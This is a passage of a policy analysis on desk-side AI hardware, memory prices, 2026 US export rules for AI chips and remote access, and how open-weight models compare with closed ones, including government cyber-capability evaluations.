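Dell charges $10,000 for its DGX Spark-class machine, which Tom's Hardware considers the top of the market. The site thinks $15,000 or more for a pair, about $7,500 each, is a more reasonable benchmark. Prices were changing while it ran its tests, and Lenovo listed all its versions as "coming soon". Strix Halo computers became more expensive early in the shortage. Framework raised the price of its 128 GB desktop from $1,999 to $2,459 in January 2026, and the price has probably not fallen since.

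The cheaper Mac Studio has become good value by comparison. With an M5 Max and 128 GB of memory, it costs $5,099, according to Engadget, and has 614 GB/s of bandwidth. The Dell costs about twice as much, with the same memory capacity and less than half the bandwidth.

### Why HBM makes LPDDR expensive

Demand for HBM is a main reason for these machines' prices, even though none of them contains it. The three companies that make nearly all HBM also make most of the world's GDDR and LPDDR, and all three types of memory start as the same kind of cell on a silicon wafer. To make more HBM, a company has to use wafers that would otherwise have become other memory.

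HBM also uses those wafers inefficiently. The vertical connections take up space on each chip, and one bad layer can spoil a whole stack. Micron has said that HBM needs about three times as many wafers as DDR5, the ordinary memory in PCs, for the same capacity. Suppose the industry makes 100 wafers of ordinary memory and moves 10 of them to HBM. The supply of ordinary memory falls by 10%, and the new HBM replaces only about a third of the lost capacity. Makers of phones, PCs and servers can't easily do without memory, so they bid against one another for the remaining 90 wafers, and prices rise much more than supply fell.

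Data centers also buy LPDDR directly. Nvidia's Vera processor, which accompanies the Rubin chips, uses up to 1.5 TB of it, three times as much as the largest Mac. Apple is therefore competing for parts with companies that build AI data centers, and those companies are less sensitive to price than desktop buyers.

According to figures from the market research firm IDC, cited by TechRadar, memory costs rose by roughly 350% in a year, to about 4.5 times the old price. Apple's memory upgrade now costs 3.9 times its old price, so Apple may be doing little more than passing on its costs. Apple doesn't publish what it pays for components, so nobody outside the company can check.

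Forecasts suggest that memory will stay scarce and expensive. Micron told investors in December 2025 that it expected tight supply to last beyond 2026, and its new factory in Idaho isn't due to produce its first wafers until mid-2027. Memory makers benefit when customers expect scarcity, but buyers don't seem more hopeful. Tim Cook, in his last earnings call as Apple's chief executive, described "a hundred-year flood on the memory pricing". Apple has since declined to promise to hold its prices, according to TechRadar, and Tom's Hardware expects unified-memory machines to keep getting more expensive. A drop in spending on AI data centers could prove these forecasts wrong, because it would free wafers faster than any new factory could supply them.

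### Newer machines from Nvidia and AMD

Nvidia and AMD have released new products since the DGX Spark and the first Strix Halo computers, but none lets a small machine hold more in memory. Nvidia's RTX Spark chip is for laptops such as Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra. AMD now sells its own small computer, the Ryzen AI Halo, but it uses the existing Strix Halo chip. In November, Tom's Hardware still treated the 2025 GB10 as the rival to the M5 Ultra. In its earlier test of the M4 Max, it called Apple the only choice for anyone who wants more bandwidth from this type of chip, until another company builds as wide a connection to memory.

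### The DGX Station

Nvidia's fastest desk-side computer, the DGX Station, contains the GB300, which joins a 72-core processor to one of the Blackwell Ultra graphics processors that Nvidia sells for data centers. Nvidia announced the machine in March 2025, and computer makers such as Dell and MSI began taking orders for their versions in 2026. Ha and colleagues put the price at $80,000 or more.

By Nvidia's specifications, its 748 GB of memory consists of the graphics processor's 252 GB of HBM, with a bandwidth of 7,100 GB/s, and the main processor's 496 GB of LPDDR, with a bandwidth of 396 GB/s. The graphics processor can use both, but a model runs at full speed only if it fits in the HBM. A dense model with 405 billion parameters at 4 bits takes up 202.5 GB, so it fits and could generate at most 35 tokens per second, compared with 6 on an M5 Ultra.

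The 4-bit version of DeepSeek R1 that reviewers ran on the M3 Ultra takes up 404 GB, so about 150 GB of it would have to go into the Station's LPDDR. If the software spread the experts evenly, the Station would read about 8 of the 22 GB needed for each token from the LPDDR and the rest from the HBM. The LPDDR reads would take 21 milliseconds and the HBM reads 2. That allows about 43 tokens per second, fewer than the 54 that an M5 Ultra's bandwidth allows. Software that kept the most-used experts in the HBM would be faster. Still, for one person running a very large mixture-of-experts model, an $80,000 computer with a data-center chip may generate text no faster than a $22,299 Mac.

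With many users, the Station is far ahead of the H20. The earlier comparison of the H20 with cards that lack HBM used Llama 3 70B at 4 bits and conversations of about 4,000 tokens. On that workload, the Station's HBM would have room for the weights and around 165 conversations, each of which could get more than 20 tokens per second. The H20 had room for 46 conversations. Nvidia promotes the Station both as one person's computer and as a machine that a team can share. It draws up to 1,600 watts, which an ordinary American wall socket can supply.

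This makes the Station a poor fit for any rule that sorts hardware by chip or by place. A rule on data-center chips would cover it, since its arithmetic speed is at least eight times the limit of 4,800 TPP and its memory is HBM. The rule would apply even if the machine stood beside a desk and only one researcher used it. A rule on data centers would not cover it there, or in the back office of a small company that used it to serve 165 customers. Under that second rule, moving the Station from the office to a server room would change its legal class but not what it can do.

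Link speed doesn't settle which machines count as data-center hardware either. Nvidia's fast link joins the graphics processor to the main processor inside the Station, but two Stations connect to each other through a network port of 800 gigabits per second, or 100 GB/s. That is four times as fast as the port on a DGX Spark and a ninth of the speed at which Blackwell chips exchange data within a rack, so a link-speed limit set to cover racks would not cover the Station.

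### Price as a dividing line

Price is another possible dividing line between consumer and data-center hardware. In 2025 the well-known desk-side machines cost less than $10,000, while a server with eight data-center chips cost a few hundred thousand. Whole servers still cost far more than desk-side machines. The price of a desk-side machine is also an obstacle for individuals. Viticci, who likes his M5 Ultra, concedes that its price would pay for several years of the most expensive Anthropic subscription. Few people will buy a 512 GB Mac when a provider sells them a better model for much less.

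But price no longer separates individual pieces of consumer hardware from data-center hardware. An RTX Pro 6000 at $16,000 costs more than the $10,000 to $12,000 that Chinese companies reportedly paid for an H20 in 2025, and a 512 GB Mac costs about twice as much as the H20 did. Per gigabyte of memory, the order is partly reversed. The DGX Station costs $107 or a little more, the RTX Pro 6000 costs $167, and the RTX 5090, a gaming card, costs $266. Price is a worse guide to the category than memory bandwidth density or link speed.

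Price would be an even worse basis for a rule, because it can change when the hardware doesn't. If a government had exempted every machine under $10,000, the 512 GB Mac Studio would have counted as a consumer product in 2025, but its 2026 successor with the same amount of memory would not. The RTX Pro 6000 would have lost its exemption without any change to the card. When memory becomes cheap again, both might fall below $10,000, along with faster machines.

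Sellers and buyers can also change a machine's price without changing how it runs language models. A 16 TB drive adds $7,500 to the price of a Mac Studio but doesn't let it run a larger model at a useful speed. A buyer who wants to stay under a price limit can order two 256 GB machines and a cable, which is already the cheaper choice.

High prices also keep out students and hobbyists, whom most governance proposals would leave alone, but they hardly affect companies of the size that export rules are written for. The $16 billion that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent committed to H20 orders would buy more than 700,000 Mac Studios with 512 GB, if Apple could get enough memory to build them.

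## 2026: Rules based on memory bandwidth and on total data-center computing power

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued two chip rules in 2026, neither of which uses price. The January rule uses a chip's total memory bandwidth, whatever the type of memory. The November rule uses the total computing power that a data center provides to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

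### Case-by-case review for the H200

Since 2023, BIS had presumed it would refuse any application to send the most powerful data-center chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a computing speed, measured as TPP, of less than 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" of less than 6,500 GB/s. DRAM is the standard kind of working memory in computers, and HBM, GDDR and LPDDR are all forms of it.

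The rule gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the MI325X explains why the limits are set where they are. Its TPP is about 20,919, 0.4% under the limit, and AMD lists its memory bandwidth as 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's next data-center chip, the B200, exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s. BIS set the limits between two generations of data-center chips, far above any consumer product.

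IFP had proposed in 2025 that BIS measure memory bandwidth alongside TPP, because rules based on TPP alone had allowed exports of the H20. BIS instead used the measurement to loosen its controls. Every chip that needed a license before January still needs one, but the bandwidth limit now determines which applications BIS seriously considers. The new limit is more than four times the 1,400 GB/s that press reports attributed to the government's H20 restrictions nine months earlier.

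### How the rule counts memory and links

The rule defines total DRAM bandwidth as the combined bandwidth, in GB/s, between a chip and all its DRAM. It covers memory inside the processor's package, with HBM as an example, and memory outside it, with GDDR as an example. It doesn't name LPDDR, but a note requires exporters to include the bandwidth to any DRAM, wherever it is located, so a Mac's LPDDR counts in the same way as an H200's HBM. By contrast, GDDR and LPDDR hardly matter under the December 2024 test for HBM.

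IFP had worried that a rule based on HBM would miss a chip with very fast GDDR. The January definition would cover such a chip, although no current GDDR card comes close to the threshold. The sixteen GDDR7 chips on an RTX 5090 provide 1,792 GB/s in total, and a designer would need 59 such chips to reach 6,500 GB/s.

"Interconnect bandwidth" is the combined transfer rate, in both directions, over all of a chip's inputs and outputs. It includes the system bus but excludes connections to other chips in the same package. For the H200 it is about 1,028 GB/s, 900 from NVLink and 128 from PCIe. BIS does not limit interconnect bandwidth, but exporters must report it, along with the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, peak power use and the capacity of any memory in its package.

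A chip can also read another chip's memory over the link between them. An exporter may leave that traffic out of total DRAM bandwidth only if it already counts as interconnect bandwidth, so a maker can't lower the total by connecting memory through a bridge chip. In Nvidia's DGX Station, the graphics processor can also use the main processor's LPDDR memory. The machine's total DRAM bandwidth is 7,100 or about 7,500 GB/s, depending on how the exporter counts the link between the two processors, and both figures are over the limit.

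### What the exporter has to prove

Being under both limits isn't enough. To get case-by-case review, an exporter also has to certify that:

- the sale won't delay orders from US customers or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them;
- shipments of the chip to China and Macau, measured in TPP, will be at most half of what US customers have received since it went on sale;
- the chips aren't for military, weapons or intelligence use, and the buyer screens anyone who will use them remotely;
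- an independent laboratory in the United States will check each shipment's specifications before export, which it can do on a sample of the chips.

A buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS's approval to transfer model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the application. The exporter must also list the expected remote users from eight countries, including China and Russia.

The laboratory check differs from the 2023 rule, under which BIS takes a chip's speed from the maker's manual or brochure. The limit of half of US sales matters more to chip designers, because a chip made only for China has no US sales and its limit would be zero. Nvidia therefore couldn't use this route for a new version of the H20, but it can use it for the H200, which is much more powerful.

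The change covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes it will deny a license if the chips go to a Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere, so a Shanghai company's office in Singapore faces a stricter policy than its headquarters.

Nvidia's RTX 4090 and RTX Pro 6000 are far below both limits, so an exporter could in principle apply to sell them under the January rule. But the rule's conditions suit large orders of server chips, and notifying BIS under License Exception NAC is much less work for a card that isn't a data-center product.

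### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could still rent one in another country. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). Countries near China, including Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, then became some of the largest importers of advanced US chips (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026).

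BIS (2026) announced a rule in response on November 15, with the stated aim of keeping companies from using data centers in third countries to get around its restrictions. The rule took effect four days later, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027. Exporters need a license to send covered chips or computers to a data center if they know that it gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS reviews the applications case by case.

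*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the advanced chips and listed equipment in a group. Only the TPP that covered companies can use counts toward the threshold, and BIS adds those companies' access together. Suppose a data center in Malaysia has 5,000 H100s, each with a TPP of 15,832. If it rents 300 to one Chinese company and 400 to another, their combined access is 11.1 million TPP, and no license is necessary. If it rented them another 100, the total would be 12.7 million, and the next shipment of chips to the data center would need a license.

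An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the 800 chips between two buildings that work together, although spreading chips over several sites could in theory keep a company below the older supercomputer limit. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), linked data centers are facilities with a network connection that lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. The connection can be purely digital, and distance doesn't matter.

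BIS has set the threshold fairly low, at 12 million TPP. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan from January 2025 that BIS never enforced and has now rescinded, would have let each customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a license. Twelve million TPP is about 750,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and a training run of 10^26 operations would take more than four years at that speed. Serving a model takes much less computing power. DeepSeek generates about 50 answers at once on each of its H800 chips. At that rate, 757 H800s could serve about 38,000 people at once without crossing the threshold.

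### What a data center is, and who has to check

Law firms that summarized the rule describe a covered data center by what it provides and to whom, with no minimum floor space, electrical power or number of servers. BIS had used electrical power as a measure in its May 2025 guidance, which told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. It's unclear whether a locked office with forty workstations would now count as a data center, but the question hardly matters because forty RTX Pro 6000 cards have a total TPP of about 320,000, less than 3% of the 12 million threshold.

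The exporter has to find out who will use the chips. It must get information from the data center about how the operator screens its customers, including whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls those customers. If the operator can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. The exporter may also have to ask whom the customers serve, because, according to Holland & Knight, the rule covers a customer from elsewhere that trains AI models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.

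If an operator starts renting chips to covered companies above the threshold after delivery, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs authorization, even though the chips have not moved. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Earlier in the year, BIS had said that legitimate operators could keep using their chips until further notice, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The rule exempts computing power that serves only commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

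BIS has a second test, with no minimum size. Since 2023, exporters have needed a license to ship advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in an embargoed country. BIS now says that this has always covered shipments to a data center that provides more than 50% of its computing power to such a company. On that reading, exporters needed a license to supply a data center abroad that had only one eight-chip H100 server if a Chinese company was going to rent five of the chips, although the server has only about 1% of 12 million TPP.

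### What remains of the consumer exemption

The November rule covers the chips in entry 3A090, apart from HBM sold separately, and the computers in 4A090 that contain those chips. The 2023 exclusion for slower chips that aren't meant for data centers is part of 3A090, so it also applies under the November rule.

Faster consumer products have less protection. The RTX 4090 is covered by the entry, so exporters need NAC to ship it to China without a license. The data-center control allows no license exceptions unless BIS provides otherwise, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An exporter that knows its RTX 4090s will go to a data center above the threshold therefore needs a license, just as it would for H100s. NAC presumably still works for other sales to China, because it isn't on the law firms' lists of exceptions that BIS removed along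 with the AI Diffusion Rule.

The rule also requires licenses to ship covered chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever uses them, unless the recipient is a US company or belongs to one. Most license exceptions don't apply to these countries. A wholesaler in Singapore may therefore need a license for RTX 4090s that end up in gaming PCs, but it can import Macs and Strix Halo computers as before.

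BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are data-center products until the manufacturer shows otherwise. The November rule removes two ways of showing otherwise if the chip's designer or the designer's parent company is in a country of concern. A chip that such a designer intends for desktop computers can therefore fall under the data-center controls.

SIA (2025), the US chip industry's trade association, had complained that the AI Diffusion Rule controlled consumer products as well as data-center products, "regardless of use case or cluster size". The November threshold largely addresses that complaint, but the new requirement for the five countries does so only for products below 4,800 TPP.

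### Seven machines and five tests

The table applies five tests to the desk-side machines and to the H100 and H200: the 2022 link limit, the 4,800 TPP limit, whether the maker sells the product for data centers, whether the product has HBM, and the January limit on total DRAM bandwidth. Some of the figures depend on assumptions.

- The link figures leave out connections within one package, as the January definition does.
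- Nvidia gives the DGX Station's AI speed as 20,000 trillion operations per second, which seems to include the shortcut of skipping multiplications by zero. Without it, the TPP is probably about 40,000. National Law Review estimates 54,000 for the B300, the same type of processor in a server.
- Nvidia gives the DGX Spark's AI speed in the same way. Halving it to remove the shortcut gives a TPP of about 2,000.
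- The Strix Halo figure covers only the graphics processor, which does 14.8 trillion operations per second at 32 bits. Adding the chip's separate AI unit would bring it to roughly 900.
- Apple publishes no TPP for the M5 Ultra, only a claim that its peak AI speed is 4.3 to 4.5 times the M3 Ultra's. With Willison's figure for the M3 Ultra, that means 112 to 117 trillion operations per second.

| Hardware | Links, both directions (2022 limit: 600 GB/s) | TPP (limit: 4,800) | Sold for data centers? | HBM? | Total DRAM bandwidth (January limit: 6,500 GB/s) |
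|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 / H200 | About 1,030, over | 15,832, over | Yes | Yes | 3,350 / 4,800, under |
| Nvidia DGX Station | 900 or more, over | 40,000–54,000, over | Unclear | Yes | 7,100–7,500, over |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 | 128, under | About 8,000, over | Server edition yes, workstation edition no | No | 1,792, under |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 64, under | 5,285, over | No | No | 1,008, under |
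| Nvidia DGX Spark | About 50, under | About 2,000, under | No | No | 273, under |
| AMD Strix Halo | Under 100, under | About 470, under | No | No | 256, under |
| Apple M5 Ultra | About 120, under | 1,800–3,700, under | No | No | About 1,200, under |

The range for the M5 Ultra is wide because TPP depends on the number of bits in each operation. If Apple's peak is for 16-bit numbers, which is likely for units that multiply matrices, the TPP is about 1,800, or 37% of the 4,800 limit. At 32 bits, the higher claim would give about 3,700, or 78%. The exporter would also have to count the chip's other processing units, which might add several hundred.

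The control on weaker data-center chips starts at a TPP of 2,400 and a performance density of 1.6. If the higher estimate for the M5 Ultra is right, its TPP is 3,700, and it meets both conditions unless it covers more than about 2,300 square millimeters. It is probably smaller, so it would fall outside the control only under the marketing test, because Apple sells it for desktop use. If the next Ultra chip improves as much as this one did, its TPP will pass 4,800 even from the lower estimate, and exporters will have to notify BIS before they ship a Mac Studio with that chip to China.

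None of the five tests separates all the desk-side machines from the data-center chips. The link limit and the presence of HBM come closest, grouping only one desk-side machine, the DGX Station, with the H100 and H200. BIS uses neither to classify finished chips today, and both would miss data-center products such as Nvidia's L40S and Qualcomm's AI200.

The TPP limit puts the two graphics cards on the data-center side and the M5 Ultra on the other side with the small computers, even though the M5 Ultra can hold a much larger model than either card. The marketing test works for most products, but it doesn't clearly classify the DGX Station, and it classifies the RTX Pro 6000 differently depending on the edition.

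The January bandwidth limit is high enough that the H200 falls below it along with a Strix Halo mini PC, and the DGX Station is the only desk-side machine above it. BIS intended this, having chosen the number to let the H200 through. A lower limit would better separate consumer from data-center hardware. A limit of 2,500 GB/s, for example, would fall between the RTX Pro 6000 and the H100, and the Station would still be the only desk-side machine above it.

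But there is less room there than the table suggests. Nvidia's older A100 has a memory bandwidth of 2,039 GB/s, only 14% more than the RTX Pro 6000, so a limit of 2,500 GB/s would exempt it, along with the L40S at 864 GB/s. Consumer machines are also getting closer. Apple raised the Ultra chip's bandwidth by half between 2025 and 2026, and two more increases of that size would take a Mac to nearly 2,800 GB/s.

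### How many machines make 12 million TPP

National Law Review calculates that exceeding the November threshold takes 758 H100s or H200s, or four of Nvidia's racks with 72 B300 chips each. The table shows how many desk-side machines it would take, and their combined memory bandwidth.

| Hardware | TPP each | Number needed | Combined memory bandwidth (million GB/s) | In the covered entries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
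| H100 / H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 2.5 / 3.6 | Yes |
| DGX Station | 40,000–54,000 | 223–301 | 1.6–2.1 | Yes |
| RTX Pro 6000 | About 8,000 | About 1,500 | 2.7 | Yes |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 2,271 | 2.3 | Yes |
| DGX Spark | About 2,000 | About 6,000 | 1.6 | No |
| M5 Ultra | 1,800–3,700 | 3,200–6,700 | 3.9–8.2 | No |
| Strix Halo | About 470 | About 25,300 | 6.5 | No |

The numbers for the last three machines are hypothetical. If WilmerHale is right that aggregate TPP counts only advanced chips and listed equipment, Macs and the DGX Spark add nothing to the total. A data center could then rent out 10,000 Mac Studios to a Chinese company and still have an aggregate TPP of zero. Hardly anyone would, because Macs are expensive and perform poorly when serving many users.

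Gaming cards are a more realistic case. The entry doesn't cover the RTX 4090 D, Nvidia's slightly slower version of the RTX 4090 for China. A data center with 2,600 of them would have more than 12 million TPP in total, but none of it would count under the rule. A data center with 2,300 ordinary RTX 4090s would be over the threshold.

The H20's specifications also put it outside 3A090, so a foreign operator could add any number of H20 servers without reaching the threshold. The November rule lets BIS close such gaps one at a time by notifying a company that specific items need a license. Its 2025 notice to Nvidia about the H20 may already cover some of these cases.

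### Counting the user's access

BIS counts the computing power that covered companies can use, so it can leave private owners out of the rule without deciding whether their hardware is a consumer product. A DGX Station reaches at most 0.45% of the threshold, and an RTX 4090 reaches about 0.04%. Moving the Station from an office to a server room doesn't change its share.

The threshold limits training much better than it limits the use of finished models. Chips that train one large model together have to exchange results, so the sites that house them are linked and their TPP is added together. Users' conversations don't depend on one another, so a Chinese company could rent 11 million TPP from each of five unconnected operators and serve about 170,000 people at once without any of the five crossing the threshold. The operators wouldn't meet the 50% test either, as long as the company used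 less than half of each one's capacity.

The rule also applies only to data centers outside the United States. National Law Review points out that chips in a US data center have never been exported, so the rule doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents them there.

The rule may not survive. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access, but Congress hasn't passed it. The law firm WilmerHale sees this as a sign that the rule's legal basis is unclear, at least for the parts that regulate a service provided by foreign companies. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which WilmerHale takes as evidence of disagreement within the government. If a court found that BIS lacks authority over remote access, the older tests of the chip itself would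 remain, along with the difficulties shown in the table of seven machines.

A limit on remote access doesn't affect a company that runs open-weight models on its own machines in its offices. What a Chinese company can buy depends on the hardware tests, which don't limit memory capacity. It can order Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory without a license or a notice to BIS, provided that no restriction applies to the company itself or to its use of the machines.

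## 2026: How capable the models that fit on a desk are

The usefulness of a Mac with 512 GB of memory for AI depends on the models that developers release for anyone to download. In 2026 the strongest of these came mostly from Chinese companies, and several are now too large for any single desktop computer.

### The leading open-weight models and the machines that hold them

The table below uses Epoch AI's average of 0.54 bytes per parameter for a 4-bit model. It caps a model's memory use at seven-eighths of a Mac's total, the share Dave Lee reached when he ran DeepSeek R1. Prices are Apple's for late 2026.

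| Model | Parameters (active per token) | Size at 4 bits | Smallest set of Macs | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 285 billion (13 billion) | 154 GB | One with 256 GB | $10,799 |
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | 744 billion (40 billion) | 402 GB | One with 512 GB | $22,299 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1.02 trillion (42 billion) | 551 GB | Two with 512 GB | $44,598 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 864 GB | Two with 512 GB, barely | $44,598 |
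| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 1,512 GB | Four with 512 GB | $89,196 |

The Beijing company Z.ai makes the GLM models. Its page *GLM-5* lists 744 billion parameters for GLM-5.2, while SemiAnalysis counts 753 billion in the released files and reports that GLM-5.3 has the same base model. The figures for the V4 models come from DeepSeek. Nvidia (2026) gives 1.65 trillion parameters for the August release of V4 Pro, which would leave two Macs almost no room for the key-value cache. Kimi K3 is Moonshot AI's successor to the K2 models, and its size comes from Nvidia's description. The MiMo row uses the figures in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5*. Xiaomi has since released MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which needs the same two Macs if its size hasn't changed much.

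The biggest model isn't clearly the best. In August 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave GLM-5.3 a score of 60 on its Intelligence Index, level with Kimi K3, according to SemiAnalysis. By that measure, someone who runs GLM-5.3 on one Mac loses nothing by not running Kimi K3, which needs four. DeepSeek's smaller model, Flash, also comes close to its larger one, Pro. According to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, the hosting company FriendliAI's copy of the model card, Flash matches Pro in reasoning if it can think for longer, but is slightly behind on factual knowledge and the most complex agent tasks. At 4 bits, Flash is too large for one DGX Spark or Strix Halo computer, but it fits on two linked Sparks.

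### How far these models trail the closed ones

The best closed models, which users can reach only through their developers, are still ahead of the best open-weight models. Epoch AI measures the lead with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap between the two dates was four months. An earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025 found an average gap of three months.

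Four months is a lenient figure. Epoch AI resamples the benchmark scores and treats an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the samples, so an open model with a somewhat lower score can pass. If Epoch requires a higher score outright, the gap grows to six months. Open models were 8 points behind on average, which corresponds to about seven months, since Epoch finds that the best score rises by 14 points a year.

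The measured lag between open and closed models also depends on where one starts counting. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6. That beat the 150.0 that GPT-5 had scored eight months earlier, in August 2025, but not the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier, in November. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, counts from the first day any closed model reached the open model's score on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2.

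Public benchmarks probably overstate how capable open models are. Epoch warns that these models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows this pattern in one model. GLM-5.2 solved 75% of a public set of software problems, compared with 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test that requires rewriting a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

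*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often reach open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. CAISI avoided this problem by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers, and still found a large gap on the private test.

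### The gap on cyberattacks

Governments worry more about particular dangerous skills than about average ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models on hacking in July 2026. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the two models performed like closed models that were four to seven months older. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

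One of the two kinds of test AISI used was a set of 70 separate tasks, some suited to a novice with a technical background and others to an expert with ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

The other test was an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, with 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model from seven months earlier that wasn't the best at hacking even then. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and they lack the active defenders a real company might have. But the larger gap fits the idea that open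 models are weaker at long tasks than at short ones.

CAISI also found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. This agreement is fairly convincing because the two institutes used different tests. The gap may have widened since. AISI cautioned that its result didn't show whether open models would match GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, two closed models from April 2026 that brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index. Part of that change may come from Epoch's method, which differs from AISI's.

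A model that is six months behind can still do harm. In one test on the same list, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at about $1,000 each. The attacks worked on six releases of the browser. GLM-5.3 has the same number of parameters as GLM-5.2, so it fits on one 512 GB Mac.

### The delay on a single graphics card

Most people who run models at home have much less memory than that. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the performance of the best closed models takes 6 to 12 months to become available on one high-end gaming card.

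To find the largest model that fits on a card, Epoch took the card's memory, subtracted about 7 GB for the key-value cache of an 8,000-token text and about 2 GB for other software, and divided the rest by 0.54 bytes per parameter. That allows 27 billion parameters on an RTX 4090 and about 40 billion on an RTX 5090. Epoch then fitted one trend line to the best closed models and another to the best open models within these limits, and measured the average gap between the lines in months.

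| Measure | What it tests | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Mix of benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

The first row partly repeats the next two, because the index contains both tests. The delay is longest for users' own preferences, which fits Epoch's suspicion that small models do better on benchmarks than in everyday use. The estimate also assumes short texts. Epoch notes that reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens for one answer, and their cache would then need about 16 GB, leaving room on an RTX 5090 for only about 25 billion parameters. But Epoch also left out larger models that owners can run more slowly by using the computer's ordinary memory.

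In late November 2026, the 2025 estimate was still the latest on consumer hardware in Epoch's list of its research, but Epoch's ECI scores allow a rough check. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, scored 144.9 in February 2026. The 35-billion-parameter model takes up about 19 GB at 4 bits, so it fits on an RTX 5090. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 144.6 eleven months earlier. Epoch's confidence interval for Qwen runs from 141 to 151, and the hosted version may do better than the downloadable one, so this only suggests that the delay hasn't shrunk much below a year.

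The price has changed far more. The card Epoch described cost less than $2,500, under a third of what an RTX 5090 cost by late 2026.

### What a copy on a desk loses

Lower precision matters less than it did for DeepSeek R1, because developers now release some models in roughly the format that people use at home. According to FriendliAI's copy of the model card, V4's expert weights are stored in 4 bits and most of the others in 8. The files in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* total about 1.6 TB, or 4.6 bits per parameter. Anyone with enough Macs can run these models as released. AISI presumably tested V4 Pro's released weights, since it didn't use DeepSeek's own service. If V4 Pro uses the same format as Flash, AISI's hacking results are already for a model with mostly 4-bit weights.

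CAISI tested GLM-5.2 at 8 bits because Z.ai itself seems to serve that version, so all of CAISI's hacking results for the model come from a quantized version. CAISI also repeated Z.ai's own results on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics test, and found no significant loss from rounding. At 8 bits the model takes up about 750 GB, which two 512 GB Macs can hold. An owner with one such Mac has to use a 4-bit version, which CAISI didn't test.

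Short science and mathematics questions are also a poor guide to how rounding affects an agent that works through hundreds of steps, because small differences in accuracy can compound. Suppose that a model gets each step right 99.5% of the time at 8 bits and 99% of the time at 4 bits. The difference would be hard to notice on a single question, but over 200 steps with no chance to correct mistakes, the 8-bit model would succeed 37% of the time and the 4-bit model 13%. These percentages are invented, and real agents can often recover from a mistake.

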